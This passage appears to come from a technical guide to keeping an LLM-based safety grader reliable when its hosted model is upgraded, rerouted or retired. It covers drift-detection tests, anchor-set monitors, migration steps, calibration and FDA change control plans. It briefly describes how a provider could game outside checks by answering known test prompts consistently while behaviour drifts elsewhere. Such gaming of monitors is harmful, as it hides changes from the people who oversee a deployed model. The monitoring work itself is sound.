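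In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) studied two kinds of upgrade separately. They tested the move to a larger model with four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and the move to the next release with four successive versions of MiniMax M2. They compared the judges' verdicts with human labels on four general datasets, none of them about safety.

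Increasing model size helped mainly among the smallest models. On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead judges, accuracy rose from 46.3% with the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 61.7% with the 4-billion one, but the 32-billion model reached only 67.8%. On two of the other datasets, the largest Qwen3 model scored slightly lower than the smallest. The MiniMax releases hardly differed. The largest difference between consecutive versions was 2.2 percentage points, and none of the nine such comparisons was statistically significant.

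Similar accuracy doesn't mean similar verdicts, though, as the test that Yang and colleagues used shows. McNemar's test looks only at items where one version is right and the other is wrong. Let *b* be the number of items that the new version gets right and the old one gets wrong, and *c* the number where the reverse is true. If the versions were equally good, each of these items would be as likely to fall on one side as the other, and a difference at least as large as the observed one would turn up by chance with probability

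$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

when *b* and *c* differ. Suppose a new version gets nine more of the 419 pairs right. If it corrected nine mistakes and made no new ones, *p* is 0.004, which is strong evidence of improvement. If it corrected 40 and made 31 new ones, *p* is about 0.34, which is no real evidence at all. The accuracy is the same in both cases, but in the second one 71 verdicts have changed. A benchmark might tolerate that, whereas a filter's users would notice that it now blocked messages it used to allow.

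Stronger judges were less biased, but not free of bias. When Yang and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers in each pair, the smallest Qwen3 model changed 32% of its verdicts. The MiniMax versions changed between 11.7% and 14.7%, and the newest changed the most. Taking repeated votes from one judge barely helped, because its errors were strongly correlated.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), the hardest test of the belief that newer models are better, measured whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and the two scores differed by at least two points. Other researchers agreed with these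 choices an estimated 77% of the time.

Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%. Every other model, including the newer Claude Opus 5, scored within the range that guessing could produce. With only 92 pairs, that range is wide, from about 40% to 60%, so the benchmark can't reliably rank the weaker models.

Part of the trouble came from how the models read the task. Each proposal answered a question, and the instructions told the judges not to focus on how well it did so, but Baig and colleagues found that the models often did anyway. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

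The effort setting, which controls how long a model reasons, also mattered. Fable 5 scored 48% at its lowest setting and 60% at its highest, while the other models didn't improve consistently with more effort. A developer who upgrades to a stronger model but chooses a lower effort setting could therefore lose much of the gain.

*TASTE* may understate what models can do. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes for each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 used few tokens and couldn't search the web. The labels may therefore be noisy and the models' answers hasty. However, the 77% agreement among researchers suggests that the labels contain a pattern that a model could learn.

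TASTE covers only one kind of research judgment, and an upgrade might help more with another. *TasteVal* (2026), for example, compares AI systems with human experts on their taste in experimental research. Neither benchmark tests how well a model grades harmful replies, so the reply grader's developer can't use them to choose between two versions.

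## Detecting that the model has changed

Providers announce many model changes, but developers also need to detect unannounced ones. Sending the model the same inputs at regular intervals shows whether its answers have changed. Tracking the tool's verdicts on live traffic shows whether they have changed, but they also change when users start writing different things.

### Canaries

A canary is a small fixed set of inputs that a developer sends to a model on a schedule. In the essay study *LLM Judges as Raters*, the canary was 12 essays that appeared nowhere else in the data. Each judge scored them at temperature 0 when data collection began, when the day changed and when collection ended. The study's rules required stopping and voiding the data if a judge's canary scores shifted.

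The canary detected a change when all 12 of its requests failed, because the platform had closed Claude Sonnet 4 to the researcher's account between the Portuguese and English parts of the study. Any request would have revealed this. A silent change is harder to detect because the scores still look plausible, and the developer has to decide whether a few changed scores mean anything. An unchanged model's scores also vary a little, even at temperature 0, so the developer first needs several rounds of canary results from a period with no known changes for comparison.

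Replies that usually score 6 or 7 on the reply grader make better canaries than plain refusals, because a small shift in the model changes their verdicts. Plain refusals would score 1 before and after almost any update. The timing of the rounds also matters. Sonnet 4 completed its only round less than three minutes before it scored its last Portuguese essay, so there was no earlier round to show whether the model had changed before then.

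### Comparing samples of answers

Full answers contain more information than scores. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for comparing answers. The tester sends the same prompts to a reference model and to the service under test, and collects several answers to each prompt. The reference can be a local copy if the model's weights are open, but a closed model such as Claude has to be compared with answers saved earlier from the same service.

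Let *k*(*a*, *b*) be the number of positions at which two answers to one prompt have the same token. The test estimates the distance

$$D = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

where *y* and *y*′ are answers from the reference and *z* and *z*′ are answers from the service. Suppose two reference answers match at 20 positions on average, and so do two service answers. If a reference answer and a service answer also match at 20, *D* is 0. If they match at only 14, *D* is 12. To find out whether chance could produce a distance that large, the tester shuffles the answers between the two piles many times and recomputes *D* each time. A real distance larger than 95% of the shuffled ones raises the alarm.

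Gao and colleagues' test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real change) of 77.4% when the service had quantized or watermarked the model. It used 25 prompts and about 10 short answers to each. In summer 2024, they ran the test on 31 endpoints for Llama models, counting each company's service for one model as an endpoint. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each test cost less than a dollar, but running one every hour would be expensive.

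Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, cut the cost by using prompts for which the two most likely tokens have nearly equal probability. To find such prompts, they sent very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and kept those that got more than one answer. They then sampled five of these 50 times each as a reference, and sent each one three more times at every later check. If a prompt that used to get two answers now always gets the same one, the model has probably changed. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The changelog of one host, Together AI, confirmed that one of these was a redirect from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

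The method needs a temperature near 0, so it doesn't suit the newer models that reject that setting. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor without this restriction. Every few hours it sends 800 short requests from a fixed list of prompts, converts the answers into lists of numbers and measures how far they are from those of the first batch. It accumulates evidence over successive batches, and after an alarm it uses the latest batch as the new baseline. In trials, it detected a new model version, new serving software and quantization at the next batch, but took 18 batches to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In December 2025 the monitor raised an alarm about the host Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed.

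A provider that reroutes only some requests is harder to catch. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) addressed this case, as did the newer *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm. *API-TAIL* uses a local copy of the claimed model to measure how unlikely each answer is. It adjusts for legitimate differences in settings, which tend to shift the scores of all the answers together, and then counts the answers that are still very unlikely. In 13 of 16 test settings, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting substitution in 10% of requests, using a sample of 200.

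The previous release of the same model was the hardest substitute to detect. In one setting, the test had no power against it at 10% substitution and 7% power at 25%. This is discouraging for safety tools, since a neighboring release is the most likely replacement. The test also needs the claimed model's weights, so it can't check Claude or GPT.

### Tracking token probabilities

Some providers return log probabilities with their answers. An earlier method from the same French group, which Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) describe in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in return. The reported probabilities vary slightly from call to call, so the method averages them over several calls in each of two periods. If *ā*ᵢ is the average log probability of token *i* and there are *m* tokens, it compares the periods with

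$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

and uses shuffling, as before, to judge whether *S* is too large to be chance. The method could often detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices would cost $0.14 a year, against $146 for the test from *Model Equality Testing*.

The group used it to monitor 189 endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none in the 19 OpenAI endpoints. The group also asked providers about earlier suspected changes. Two replied, and neither would give details, though one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

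Only 23% of the endpoints the group could reach returned log probabilities, and newer models such as GPT-6 Astra don't. A provider could also recognize the "x" requests and answer them consistently while changing everything else, though it would risk its reputation if this were discovered.

Such sensitive tests also flag changes that don't affect a safety tool. A new type of chip, for example, might shift every probability slightly without changing any verdict. A developer therefore also needs to measure the tool's own outcomes. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of items in a fixed test set whose outcome differs between versions, counting refusals and referrals to a person as outcomes. The new outcome may be better than the old one, but each changed item is worth checking.

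### Finding the cause of a change in scores

Suppose the reply grader flagged 10% of a chatbot's replies in October and 15% in November. The chatbot may have become less safe, the grader may have become stricter, or users may have asked different questions. If the grader flags 5% of replies to ordinary requests and 30% of replies to medical ones, a rise in medical requests from 20% to 40% of traffic raises the overall rate from 10% to 15%. Comparing flag rates within each type of request reveals this cause.

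To find out whether the chatbot or the judge has changed, the developer can rescore October's saved replies with the current judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) turns this idea into a continuous monitor. Before monitoring starts, people label an anchor set of 200 fixed items. After every fifth live item, the current judge rescores one random anchor, and the monitor records the gap between the judge's score and the human label. The chatbot can't affect this gap because the items and labels never change.

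The monitor treats the evidence as winnings from a series of bets that the judge has become harsher:

$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1 + \lambda_i\,(q_0 - g_i)\big)$$

Here *g*ᵢ is the gap on the *i*-th anchor, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and *q*₀ is the average gap at the start. The bet size λᵢ depends only on earlier anchors. A second product with the sign reversed bets that the judge has become more lenient. If the judge hasn't changed, each factor averages 1, so the winnings have no tendency to grow. Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, then guarantees that

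$$P\big(W_n \ge 1/\alpha \ \text{for some } n\big) \le \alpha$$

The guarantee is "anytime-valid", meaning it holds for every *n* at once. The developer can check after each item and stop at any time, and the chance of ever getting a false alarm stays at or below α. An ordinary test at the 5% level controls false alarms only for one planned check. A developer who ran an independent 5% test every week would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. In one of Li's simulations, rerunning an ordinary test after every anchor raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

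Li set α at 10% and divided it among five scoring criteria and two directions, so an alarm requires winnings of 100. If the gap stayed 0.1 below its starting level and the bet size were 0.5, the winnings would grow by 5% per anchor and pass 100 after 95 anchors, or 475 live items.

A second monitor watches the live scores, comparing each topic with its own starting level. If only this monitor raises an alarm, Li's rule attributes the change to the chatbot. If the anchors raise an alarm before the live monitor does, or within a set number of items after it, the rule attributes the change to the judge. The waiting period is needed because a stricter judge also lowers the live scores, and the live monitor may react before the anchors do. With only 50 anchors and one rescored every 20 items, the rule wrongly attributed the change to the chatbot in 48 of 60 runs. With 200 anchors and one rescored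 every five items, it never did.

Li also tried two real changes to the judge. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash made the judge slightly more lenient, and the anchors detected this in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another, typically after about 500 items. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, the rule, now with a waiting period of 300 items, attributed the problem to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset and all 120 on the second. In half of these runs the chatbot had also become worse, but the rule is designed to report only the judge in that case, so a developer would still have to check the chatbot after fixing the judge.

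If the company changes its safety policy, the anchors' old human labels are no longer the right standard for the judge. Because the method pools all anchors, a change that affects only the judge's decisions on self-harm could go unnoticed for a long time.

### How many items it takes

Small samples can't show small changes. To compare flag rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ in two independent samples, with 80% power at the 5% level, each sample needs about

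$$n = \frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\Big)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

items, where *p̄* is the average of the two rates. For a rise from 10% to 15%, the top of the fraction is about 1.71 and the bottom is 0.0025, so each sample needs about 685 items. Halving the difference that the developer wants to detect roughly quadruples the number.

Reusing the same items takes fewer because two separate samples differ partly in which replies they happen to contain, and that difference disappears when both versions score the same replies. As in McNemar's test, only the changed verdicts then matter. Let *u* be the share of items that only the new version flags and *v* the share that only the old version flags. The number of items needed is

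$$n = \frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{u+v} + 0.84\sqrt{u+v-(u-v)^2}\Big)^2}{(u-v)^2}$$

If the new version flags an extra 6% of items and clears 1% that the old version flagged, the flag rate rises by five points, and about 220 items are enough to detect the change. If it flags an extra 10% and clears 5%, the rate also rises by five points, but detecting the change takes about 470 items.

Detecting a change takes even fewer items when the model gives numerical scores, because a score can move without crossing a threshold. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, scoring the same 20 essays with both versions gave at least 86% power to detect four of the five version shifts. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points out of 1,000, took about 100 essays.

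Rare dangerous cases are the hardest to monitor. Suppose 1 in 1,000 replies is seriously harmful, and an update cuts the share of these that the grader catches from 90% to 80%. The grader then misses twice as many harmful replies, but the overall flag rate falls by only 0.01 percentage points. Detecting the drop directly takes about 200 harmful replies in each sample. That requires roughly 200,000 live replies for each sample, and people would have to find the harmful ones that the grader missed.

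Averages can hide such changes. In Li's simulations, a monitor that pooled all topics never raised an alarm when quality fell slightly in one topic, but one that tracked each topic separately did.

In practice, the developer can detect changes by regularly rerunning a test set with many known harmful items. The test set covers only dangers that someone has thought of, and even a perfect score on 100 harmful items is consistent with a true miss rate of about 3%.

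### What to log with each verdict

Many of these checks depend on old data, so a tool should save enough with each verdict to let someone rescore the item later.

| What to save | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The item and the full prompt, as sent | Rerunning the item on another model |
| The model name requested and the name returned | Spotting some redirects |
| The platform, time and request ID | Matching verdicts to a serving fault the provider reports later |
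| Sampling and effort settings | Separating a change of settings from a change of model |
| The stop reason and any fallback model | Separating refusals and second-model verdicts from ordinary ones |
| The raw answer, before parsing | Applying a new parser or threshold |
| Versions of the prompt, parser and threshold | Ruling out the developer's own edits |
| Search results, if the tool uses them | Seeing the evidence the model had |

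The essay study saved all of its 110,571 calls word for word. A tool that handles customers' personal details may have to delete records sooner, but its developer could still keep an anchor set without personal data.

The returned model name is useful but isn't proof of which model answered, because, as Abraham and Bucknall point out, it is only the provider's statement. The model's own explanation of its behavior isn't proof either. A LessWrong post, *the name is not the model*, compares two routes to a model under one name. On one route, about one refusal in ten cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that was not in the logged prompt, and on the other route none did. The model may have invented the rule, or a hidden layer between the caller and the model may have added it, and the caller can't tell which.

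### Changes that outside tests can't see

An outside test covers only the inputs it sends. Neither a new filter for virology questions nor a change that only shortens long answers would alter the answer to "x". A 12-item canary would miss a fault that affects 0.8% of requests, like the first of Anthropic's 2025 bugs, about nine times in ten.

A test that detects a change usually can't identify the cause. According to *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026), evidence about a model's family doesn't establish its version, and evidence about an endpoint doesn't establish how the provider routes each request.

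Tests of a model's visible answers also can't guarantee that it will stay aligned after an update, as *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (ICML 2026) proves. A tool's developer therefore has to rerun the safety tests after each update, which requires knowing that an update has happened.

The developer depends on disclosure to learn of changes that tests miss. Abraham and Bucknall propose that providers report any change to hidden instructions, filters, routing or computing budgets within a fixed period, and repeat their safety evaluations when a change shifts refusals or dangerous abilities past a set limit. They acknowledge that a provider could keep its model's behavior steady on the test prompts while it drifted elsewhere. Changing the prompts regularly, or letting trusted outsiders use secret ones, would make this harder.

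## Replacing the model safely

When a provider announces a retirement, the old model and its replacement are usually both available for a while, so a developer can run both on the same items and see which verdicts change. For example, on November 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 and recommended Claude Opus 5.5 as the replacement. Access to Opus 4.5 ends on January 22, 2027, so a developer whose reply grader runs on it has 60 days from the announcement to switch.

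### A migration from start to finish

Before the announcement, the developer requests a dated snapshot instead of an alias, so that the provider can't switch them to a new model by moving the alias. They also collect an anchor set for the old and new models to score. For the reply grader, this could be 200 saved, human-labeled replies, half of them harmful. It should include plenty of borderline replies and some examples of each rare and serious kind of harm.

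Once the old model has a retirement date, the developer needs to find every program that uses it. Anthropic lets customers export their usage by API key and model, which can reveal a forgotten script. It emails customers of its own API before a retirement, but tells customers on cloud platforms to look up the dates themselves.

The old model then scores the anchor set several times to measure how much its scores normally vary between runs, and the developer saves every raw answer. Next, the new model scores the same items with the same prompt and parser.

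Sampling settings can distort the comparison. Opus 5.5 doesn't accept temperature 0, so if the grader has been running at 0, the model and the setting change together. Running Opus 4.5 at both 0 and its default temperature shows how much the setting matters. The developer should do this before moving their code to the API version of October 21, 2026, in which Anthropic removed the temperature setting for every model, including old ones.

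The next step is to decide. Suppose the anchor set gives these invented results:

| Model and threshold | Harmful replies caught, of 100 | Harmless replies flagged, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, 7 | 90 | 10 |
| New model, 7 | 82 | 4 |
| New model, 6 | 94 | 12 |

If the developer changed only the model name, the grader would miss 18 harmful replies instead of 10. With a threshold of 6, it would miss 6 harmful replies and flag two more harmless ones than before. The drop from 10 misses to 6 could be chance, but the new model at that threshold is probably at least as good as the old one, so the developer can switch to it.

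If no threshold gives acceptable results, the developer has to rewrite the prompt or try another model. A prompt tuned on the anchor set will perform better there than elsewhere, so the developer needs a separate set of labeled replies for the rewriting. The new prompt also shouldn't make the format instructions less explicit. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, answers broke the required format in 8 of 48 cases when the prompt stated it explicitly and in 34 of 48 when the prompt only implied it.

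An anchor set won't contain everything users write, so it helps to run both models on live messages for a week or two while only the old model's verdicts take effect. People then need to read only the messages on which the models disagree. It's also worth counting refusals during this period, since the new model may refuse to judge messages that the old one judged.

The developer should switch well before the retirement date. If the grader moves to Opus 5.5 on January 8, the developer has two weeks in which it can return to Opus 4.5 before that model retires on January 22. The developer should keep the old prompt, parser, threshold and API version stored together, because each threshold is right only for the model it was set for. It's also best to decide beforehand what would trigger a return, such as refusals on more than 2% of messages. After January 22, the fallback has to be human reviewers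 or another model that the developer has already tested.

### What to do with old results

Flag rates from before and after the replacement come from different models, so they aren't directly comparable. If the developer saved the replies themselves, the new model can rescore all of them, which puts every year on the same scale.

When that costs too much, a random sample can correct the overall rate. The developer rescores *n* old replies, adds up the changes in the verdicts and applies the average change to the whole archive:

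$$\hat R_{\text{new}} = R_{\text{old}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i^{\text{new}} - y_i^{\text{old}})$$

Here *y* is 1 for a flagged reply and 0 for any other. Suppose the old model flagged 10% of 10,000 replies. In a sample of 500 of them, the new model flags 35 that the old one passed and passes 10 that the old one flagged. That is a net increase of 25 flags in 500 replies, or 5 percentage points, so the new model would have flagged about 15% of the archive, give or take 2.6 points. This corrects only the total. To compare two chatbots, the developer needs a sample from each, because replacing the model may have raised the flag rate more for one chatbot's style of reply than for the other's.

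If only the scores were kept, the safest choice is to mark a break in the data where the model changed. A chart of monthly flag rates can show both models' rates for the month when both ran. If the old model flagged 11% of December's replies and the new one flagged 15%, readers can see that four percentage points of the rise came from the change of model.

### What is lost with the old model

A developer who misses the retirement date can still compare the new model's scores with the old model's saved ones, but can't get more scores from the old model. If the grader's developer suspects in March that Opus 5.5 is too lenient on medical replies, and the anchor set contains only five of them, nobody can find out how Opus 4.5 would have scored fifty more. The developer also can't run a revised prompt on the old model to separate the effect of the prompt from that of the new model.

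Before the old model becomes unavailable, it is worth using it to score far more replies than people have time to label, because people can still label those replies later, when the old model can no longer score them.

Rerouting can also invalidate a comparison between models. A developer who tested Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash side by side the morning after Google's October reroute would have compared the newer model with itself, found only ordinary noise and concluded that the upgrade was harmless. The developer should be able to spot the mistake by checking the returned model name.

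### A test to run before the switch

Zhang and Yang, who studied how upgrades shift a judge's scale, reorder its items or flatten its scores, turned those three kinds of change into a short test. It takes about 200 calls, enough for both versions to score 48 items twice. The items should come from the tool's own subject and include some clearly good and some clearly bad ones. Their own 48 were the 12 sound and 12 flawed research proposals, plus 24 ordinary submissions. The developer asks three questions in order:

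| Question | Answer is yes if | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has the new judge stopped telling items apart? | More than half its scores are the same number, or the gap between good and bad items is below 0.30 | Withhold the new judge |
| Have items changed order? | The two versions agree on the order less well than either version agrees with itself | Rescore old items, or keep the old judge |
| Has only the scale moved? | Boundary disagreement is above 10% | Calibrate |

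The gap in the first question is the difference between the average scores of the good and bad items, divided by the typical spread of scores within each group. The second question uses Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of items. If *C* pairs are in the same order under both versions and *D* pairs are in opposite orders, then, leaving ties aside,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Ten items make 45 pairs. If two versions agree on 40 pairs and disagree on 5, τ is 35/45, or 0.78.

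Withholding comes first because no other step helps when a judge gives every item the same score. Zhang and Yang found that the gap alone is an unreliable sign of this problem. When they redrew the test items at random, the collapsed Mistral judge's gap fell below 0.30 only about half the time, but its share of identical scores clearly showed the collapse.

### Calibration

To calibrate is to work out which score from one version corresponds to a given score from the other. One common method, isotonic regression, finds the conversion *h* that fits the anchor items best without ever reversing their order:

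$$\min_{h\ \text{non-decreasing}}\ \sum_i \big(h(s_i^{\text{old}}) - s_i^{\text{new}}\big)^2$$

Suppose replies that scored 5, 6, 7 and 8 under the reply grader's old model average 4.6, 4.4, 5.8 and 7.1 under the new one, with the same number of replies at each old score. The averages for 5 and 6 are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and converts both scores to 4.5. An old score of 7 becomes 5.8, and the nearest whole-number threshold for the new model is 6.

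Calibration can increase the error when a judge's new version ranks items in a different order. Zhang and Yang fitted several conversions on 40 anchor items and used them to predict the new versions' scores on other proposals. For Qwen, whose scores had mostly just shifted, the best conversions cut the average error from 0.83 points to 0.81. For Gemma, every conversion raised the error, from 1.01 points to between 1.2 and 1.4. This was partly because the old Gemma had scored all the anchors between 6 and 8, so they gave no evidence about the rest of the scale. An anchor set should therefore cover the whole range of scores.

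In one simulation, rescoring some proposals with the new Qwen predicted which ones it would put in its top 30% much better than converting the old scores did. Conversion raised the F1 score from 0.78 to 0.83. Rescoring 80 to 150 proposals and estimating the rest raised it to between 0.90 and 0.94.

### The trial on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5

The best evidence for the test comes from the upgrade from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, which was not used to set its thresholds. Zhang and Yang fixed the thresholds before the first model call, then had each version score the 48 proposals three times. The gap between sound and flawed proposals was 3.52 for GPT-5.4 and 3.11 for GPT-5.5, so there was no reason to withhold the new version. The boundary disagreement of 12.5% meant that calibration was needed.

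In the larger pool of 220 proposals, converting GPT-5.4's scores with a map fitted on the 48 proposals reduced disagreement from 33% to 19%. Some of the remaining disagreement is probably ordinary noise, since two runs of GPT-5.5 disagreed with each other on 18% of the top 30%.

The drop to 19% is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zhang and Yang made that comparison after seeing the results of their planned one. They had planned to measure whether calibrated scores would pick the same top 30% as the new model. Calibration made no difference to that, because a conversion that preserves order can't change which proposals rank highest. The unplanned comparison is still the relevant one for a tool with a fixed threshold, such as the reply grader.

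The trial also left out the question about order. On the 48 proposals, τ between the versions was 0.85, compared with 0.89 for GPT-5.4 against itself and 0.92 for GPT-5.5 against itself. By the rule in the table, the developer should have rescored the old items or kept GPT-5.4. The rule gives the same result for the Qwen upgrade, which the researchers count as a success for calibration. For all three open-weight upgrades, τ between the versions was also lower than τ for either version against itself, so the rule may flag nearly every upgrade. It needs a margin, but there is no evidence yet on how large that should be.

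### How far to trust the thresholds

Zhang and Yang set the thresholds by convention and formalized them only after they had data from the three open-weight upgrades. They found that any limit on boundary disagreement between 2% and 12% would have led to the same actions for those upgrades. But the GPT result of 12.5% was close to the limit, and only about 70% of the smaller sets they redrew from the 48 proposals gave the same answer. They recommend scoring a larger pool when a result is this close.

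The test doesn't need many items when the new judge works well. For Qwen and Gemma, random draws of 16 to 24 items gave the same diagnosis as all 48 at least 94% of the time. The mix of item types matters more, because 62% of eight-item draws made without regard to type lacked the good and bad items needed to measure the gap.

Nobody has tried the test in the field, on a replacement that the researchers didn't choose. A field trial would have to include switches between model families, which a developer may have to make when no suitable successor exists. When Zhang and Yang compared judges from different families on the same proposals, between 40% and 77% of the top 30% changed, usually more than in upgrades within a family. Yet Gemma 4 matched the human reviewers' scores better than the other five judges did, so the best available judge can also be the one that changes old results most.

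For a safety tool, the test also needs human labels on the borderline items. Even if the new model clearly separates harmless replies from harmful ones in the obvious cases, that doesn't show how many borderline harmful replies it will miss. And if the old and new versions disagree on borderline replies, the disagreement doesn't show which version is right.

### Judges that go out of date by staying the same

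A developer who fine-tunes an open-weight model as a judge can keep the same weights to avoid migrations, but the chatbots the judge grades will still change. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such judges cope with this change. The researchers divided nine chatbot models into a weak, mostly older group, which solved 17–26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems on the first try, and a strong, mostly newer group, which solved 42–50%. They fine-tuned judges on pairs of answers from one group, with one right answer in each pair, and tested whether the judges could pick the right answer in new pairs.

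Training three base models with three methods each produced nine judges. On the mathematics problems, all nine judges trained on weak models' answers did worse on strong models' answers. Part of this drop may be because a strong model's wrong answers are harder to spot. But retraining on strong answers helped in all nine cases, by up to 7.6 percentage points, so the old training data was also limiting the judges' performance. Judges trained with supervised fine-tuning, which shows them only good verdicts, gained little from retraining, while those trained with preference training, which shows them good and bad verdicts side by side, gained the most.

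The retrained judges still graded the older answers well, and some graded them better than the original judges had. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to rescore an archive with an updated judge. Continuing to train the old judge on new answers also worked well, though Singh and colleagues tried this with only one training method. Nearly all the judges did worse on questions that hadn't appeared in their training, even when the answers came from the same chatbots.

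These were mathematics and general-knowledge questions with checkable answers, so the size of the effect for safety judges is unknown. Some effect is likely, because newer chatbots may give harmful help in forms an old judge has never seen. A frozen judge therefore periodically needs fresh labeled replies from current chatbots, and may need retraining.

### Change control in medicine

Makers of medical software face a similar problem. In the United States, a significant change to a medical device normally needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which is slow for software that improves with each retraining. In December 2022, Congress let the FDA approve a list of changes in advance, in a document called a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's current guidance for AI devices is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August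 2025). Plans are optional, and the guidance isn't binding.

A plan has three parts, which Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, summarize. The reply grader isn't a medical device, but its developer could write a similar plan:

| Part | What the maker specifies | What the reply grader's developer could write |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A limited list of specific changes that tests can verify | Replace the base model with a newer snapshot; move the threshold between 5 and 8 |
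| Modification protocol | Data, retraining methods, tests with pass marks, release steps, monitoring and rollback criteria | Catch at least 90 of 100 harmful anchor replies; refuse fewer than 1%; run both models on live messages for two weeks |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined | A stricter model means more work for reviewers; a more lenient one lets harmful replies through |

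Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the maker can carry out the listed changes without another review. According to the FDA webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), the plan must list the change, and the maker must follow the plan's methods and meet its performance requirements. Otherwise, the change will usually need a new submission.

A change must also stay within the device's intended use. In an FDA example described by Brown and Szewczyk, the maker of patient-monitoring software could use a plan to retrain the model to give fewer false alarms, but not to add a claim that the software predicts something new. Similarly, the reply grader's plan might cover a new base model but not a decision to start blocking replies automatically.

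Under the FDA's 2024 edition of the same guidance, a device that deviates from its authorized plan is generally considered adulterated and misbranded, which can lead to seizure or a court order. The maker must also produce and keep the evidence it would otherwise have sent to the agency. A safety tool's developer has no such legal duty, but writing down the pass marks in advance makes it harder to lower them when the old model's retirement date is close and the new model has just failed.

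### When the supplier sets the date

The FDA's system assumes that the maker decides when to change the device. Under the FDA's 2024 text, a maker who chooses not to carry out a planned change isn't deviating from the plan, so if a retrained model fails its tests, the maker can keep the old one. A maker whose tool uses a hosted model can do that only until the provider retires the model. The plan for such a tool therefore also has to cover a failed replacement, either by naming a fallback that has already passed the same tests or by stating that the tool will shut down.

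Describing the change in enough detail is also hard. A developer who wrote a plan in early 2026 couldn't have named Opus 5.5 as the successor to Opus 4.5. The plan could cover any newer model that passes the tests, but the FDA asks developers to specify the modifications, so an entry that broad might not qualify.

Rerouting and unannounced changes fit worst, because they take effect before the maker can test them. The FDA also treats a plan that "cannot be followed" as a deviation. Read literally, this could put a maker in breach because of a change the model's provider made, though the agency might well be more lenient.

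The FDA has since taken up the problem in a discussion paper on generative AI devices, which Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported on in August. The agency recognizes that the model's developer, rather than the device maker, may start a change. Possible safeguards include periodically repeating the original tests against preset thresholds and having clinicians review samples of real use. Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy, reports in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* that the agency asks for comments specifically on updates to other companies' models and mentions change control plans as one way to handle modified devices.

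Device makers may also struggle to show that their results are reproducible. An FDA advisory committee recommended that makers of generative AI devices measure repeatability and reproducibility before approval, but noted that this may be difficult when the device uses another company's model.

The discussion paper also raises the idea of a voluntary master file, in which a model's developer would give the FDA confidential information about the model. MedTech Dive quotes a lawyer who compares this to how a gel capsule maker can tell the agency what its capsules contain without telling the drug companies that use them. The file would help the FDA understand a model that neither it nor the device maker can inspect. It wouldn't by itself give the device maker more notice of a change, or keep the old model available while the device maker tests the new one.

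## Several models, stored models and fixed rules

Careful testing keeps a tool working when its model is retired, but the tool still depends on one hosted model. A developer can reduce this dependence by using several models, storing a model that no provider can change, or doing part of the work with ordinary code.

### How many votes a panel is worth

A panel is a group of LLM judges that score the same item, with a rule such as a majority vote to combine their scores. If the judges made their mistakes independently, a large panel would almost never be wrong. But they tend to be wrong on the same items. A formula from survey statistics gives the effective number of independent votes:

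$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Here *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. At ρ = 0 their errors are unrelated, and at ρ = 1 they always make the same ones. Averaging *n* such judges removes as much noise as averaging *n*ₑff independent ones. Five judges whose errors correlate at 0.5 are equivalent to 5/3, or about 1.7, independent judges. Twenty are equivalent to about 1.9, and adding more can never raise the figure above 1/ρ, which is 2.

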